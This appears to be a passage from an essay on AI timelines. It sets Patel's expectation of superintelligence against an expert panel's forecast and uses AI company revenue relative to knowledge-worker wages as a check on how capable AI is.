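Different end points can't explain the disagreement between Patel and the panel. Patel's end point, matching the best experts in every field, is harder to reach than the panel's, beating the 90th percentile in every desk job, yet he expects it at least 17 years sooner. Some of the gap comes from timing, because the panel responded before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof, and Patel gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for his new view. But even earlier in the year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, which could still be well before 2047. Most of the remaining gap is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

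Patel's older argument for caution, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), was that companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it really matched knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion, roughly 1% of $10 trillion, the low end of those wages. Hanson has proposed a similar test, AI's share of what the economy pays for work. Revenue understates AI's ability, because AI often does a job for far less than a person's wage and companies take time to adopt it. But even if AI did the same work for a tenth of the wage, $105 billion of it would replace only about a tenth of $10 trillion in wages.
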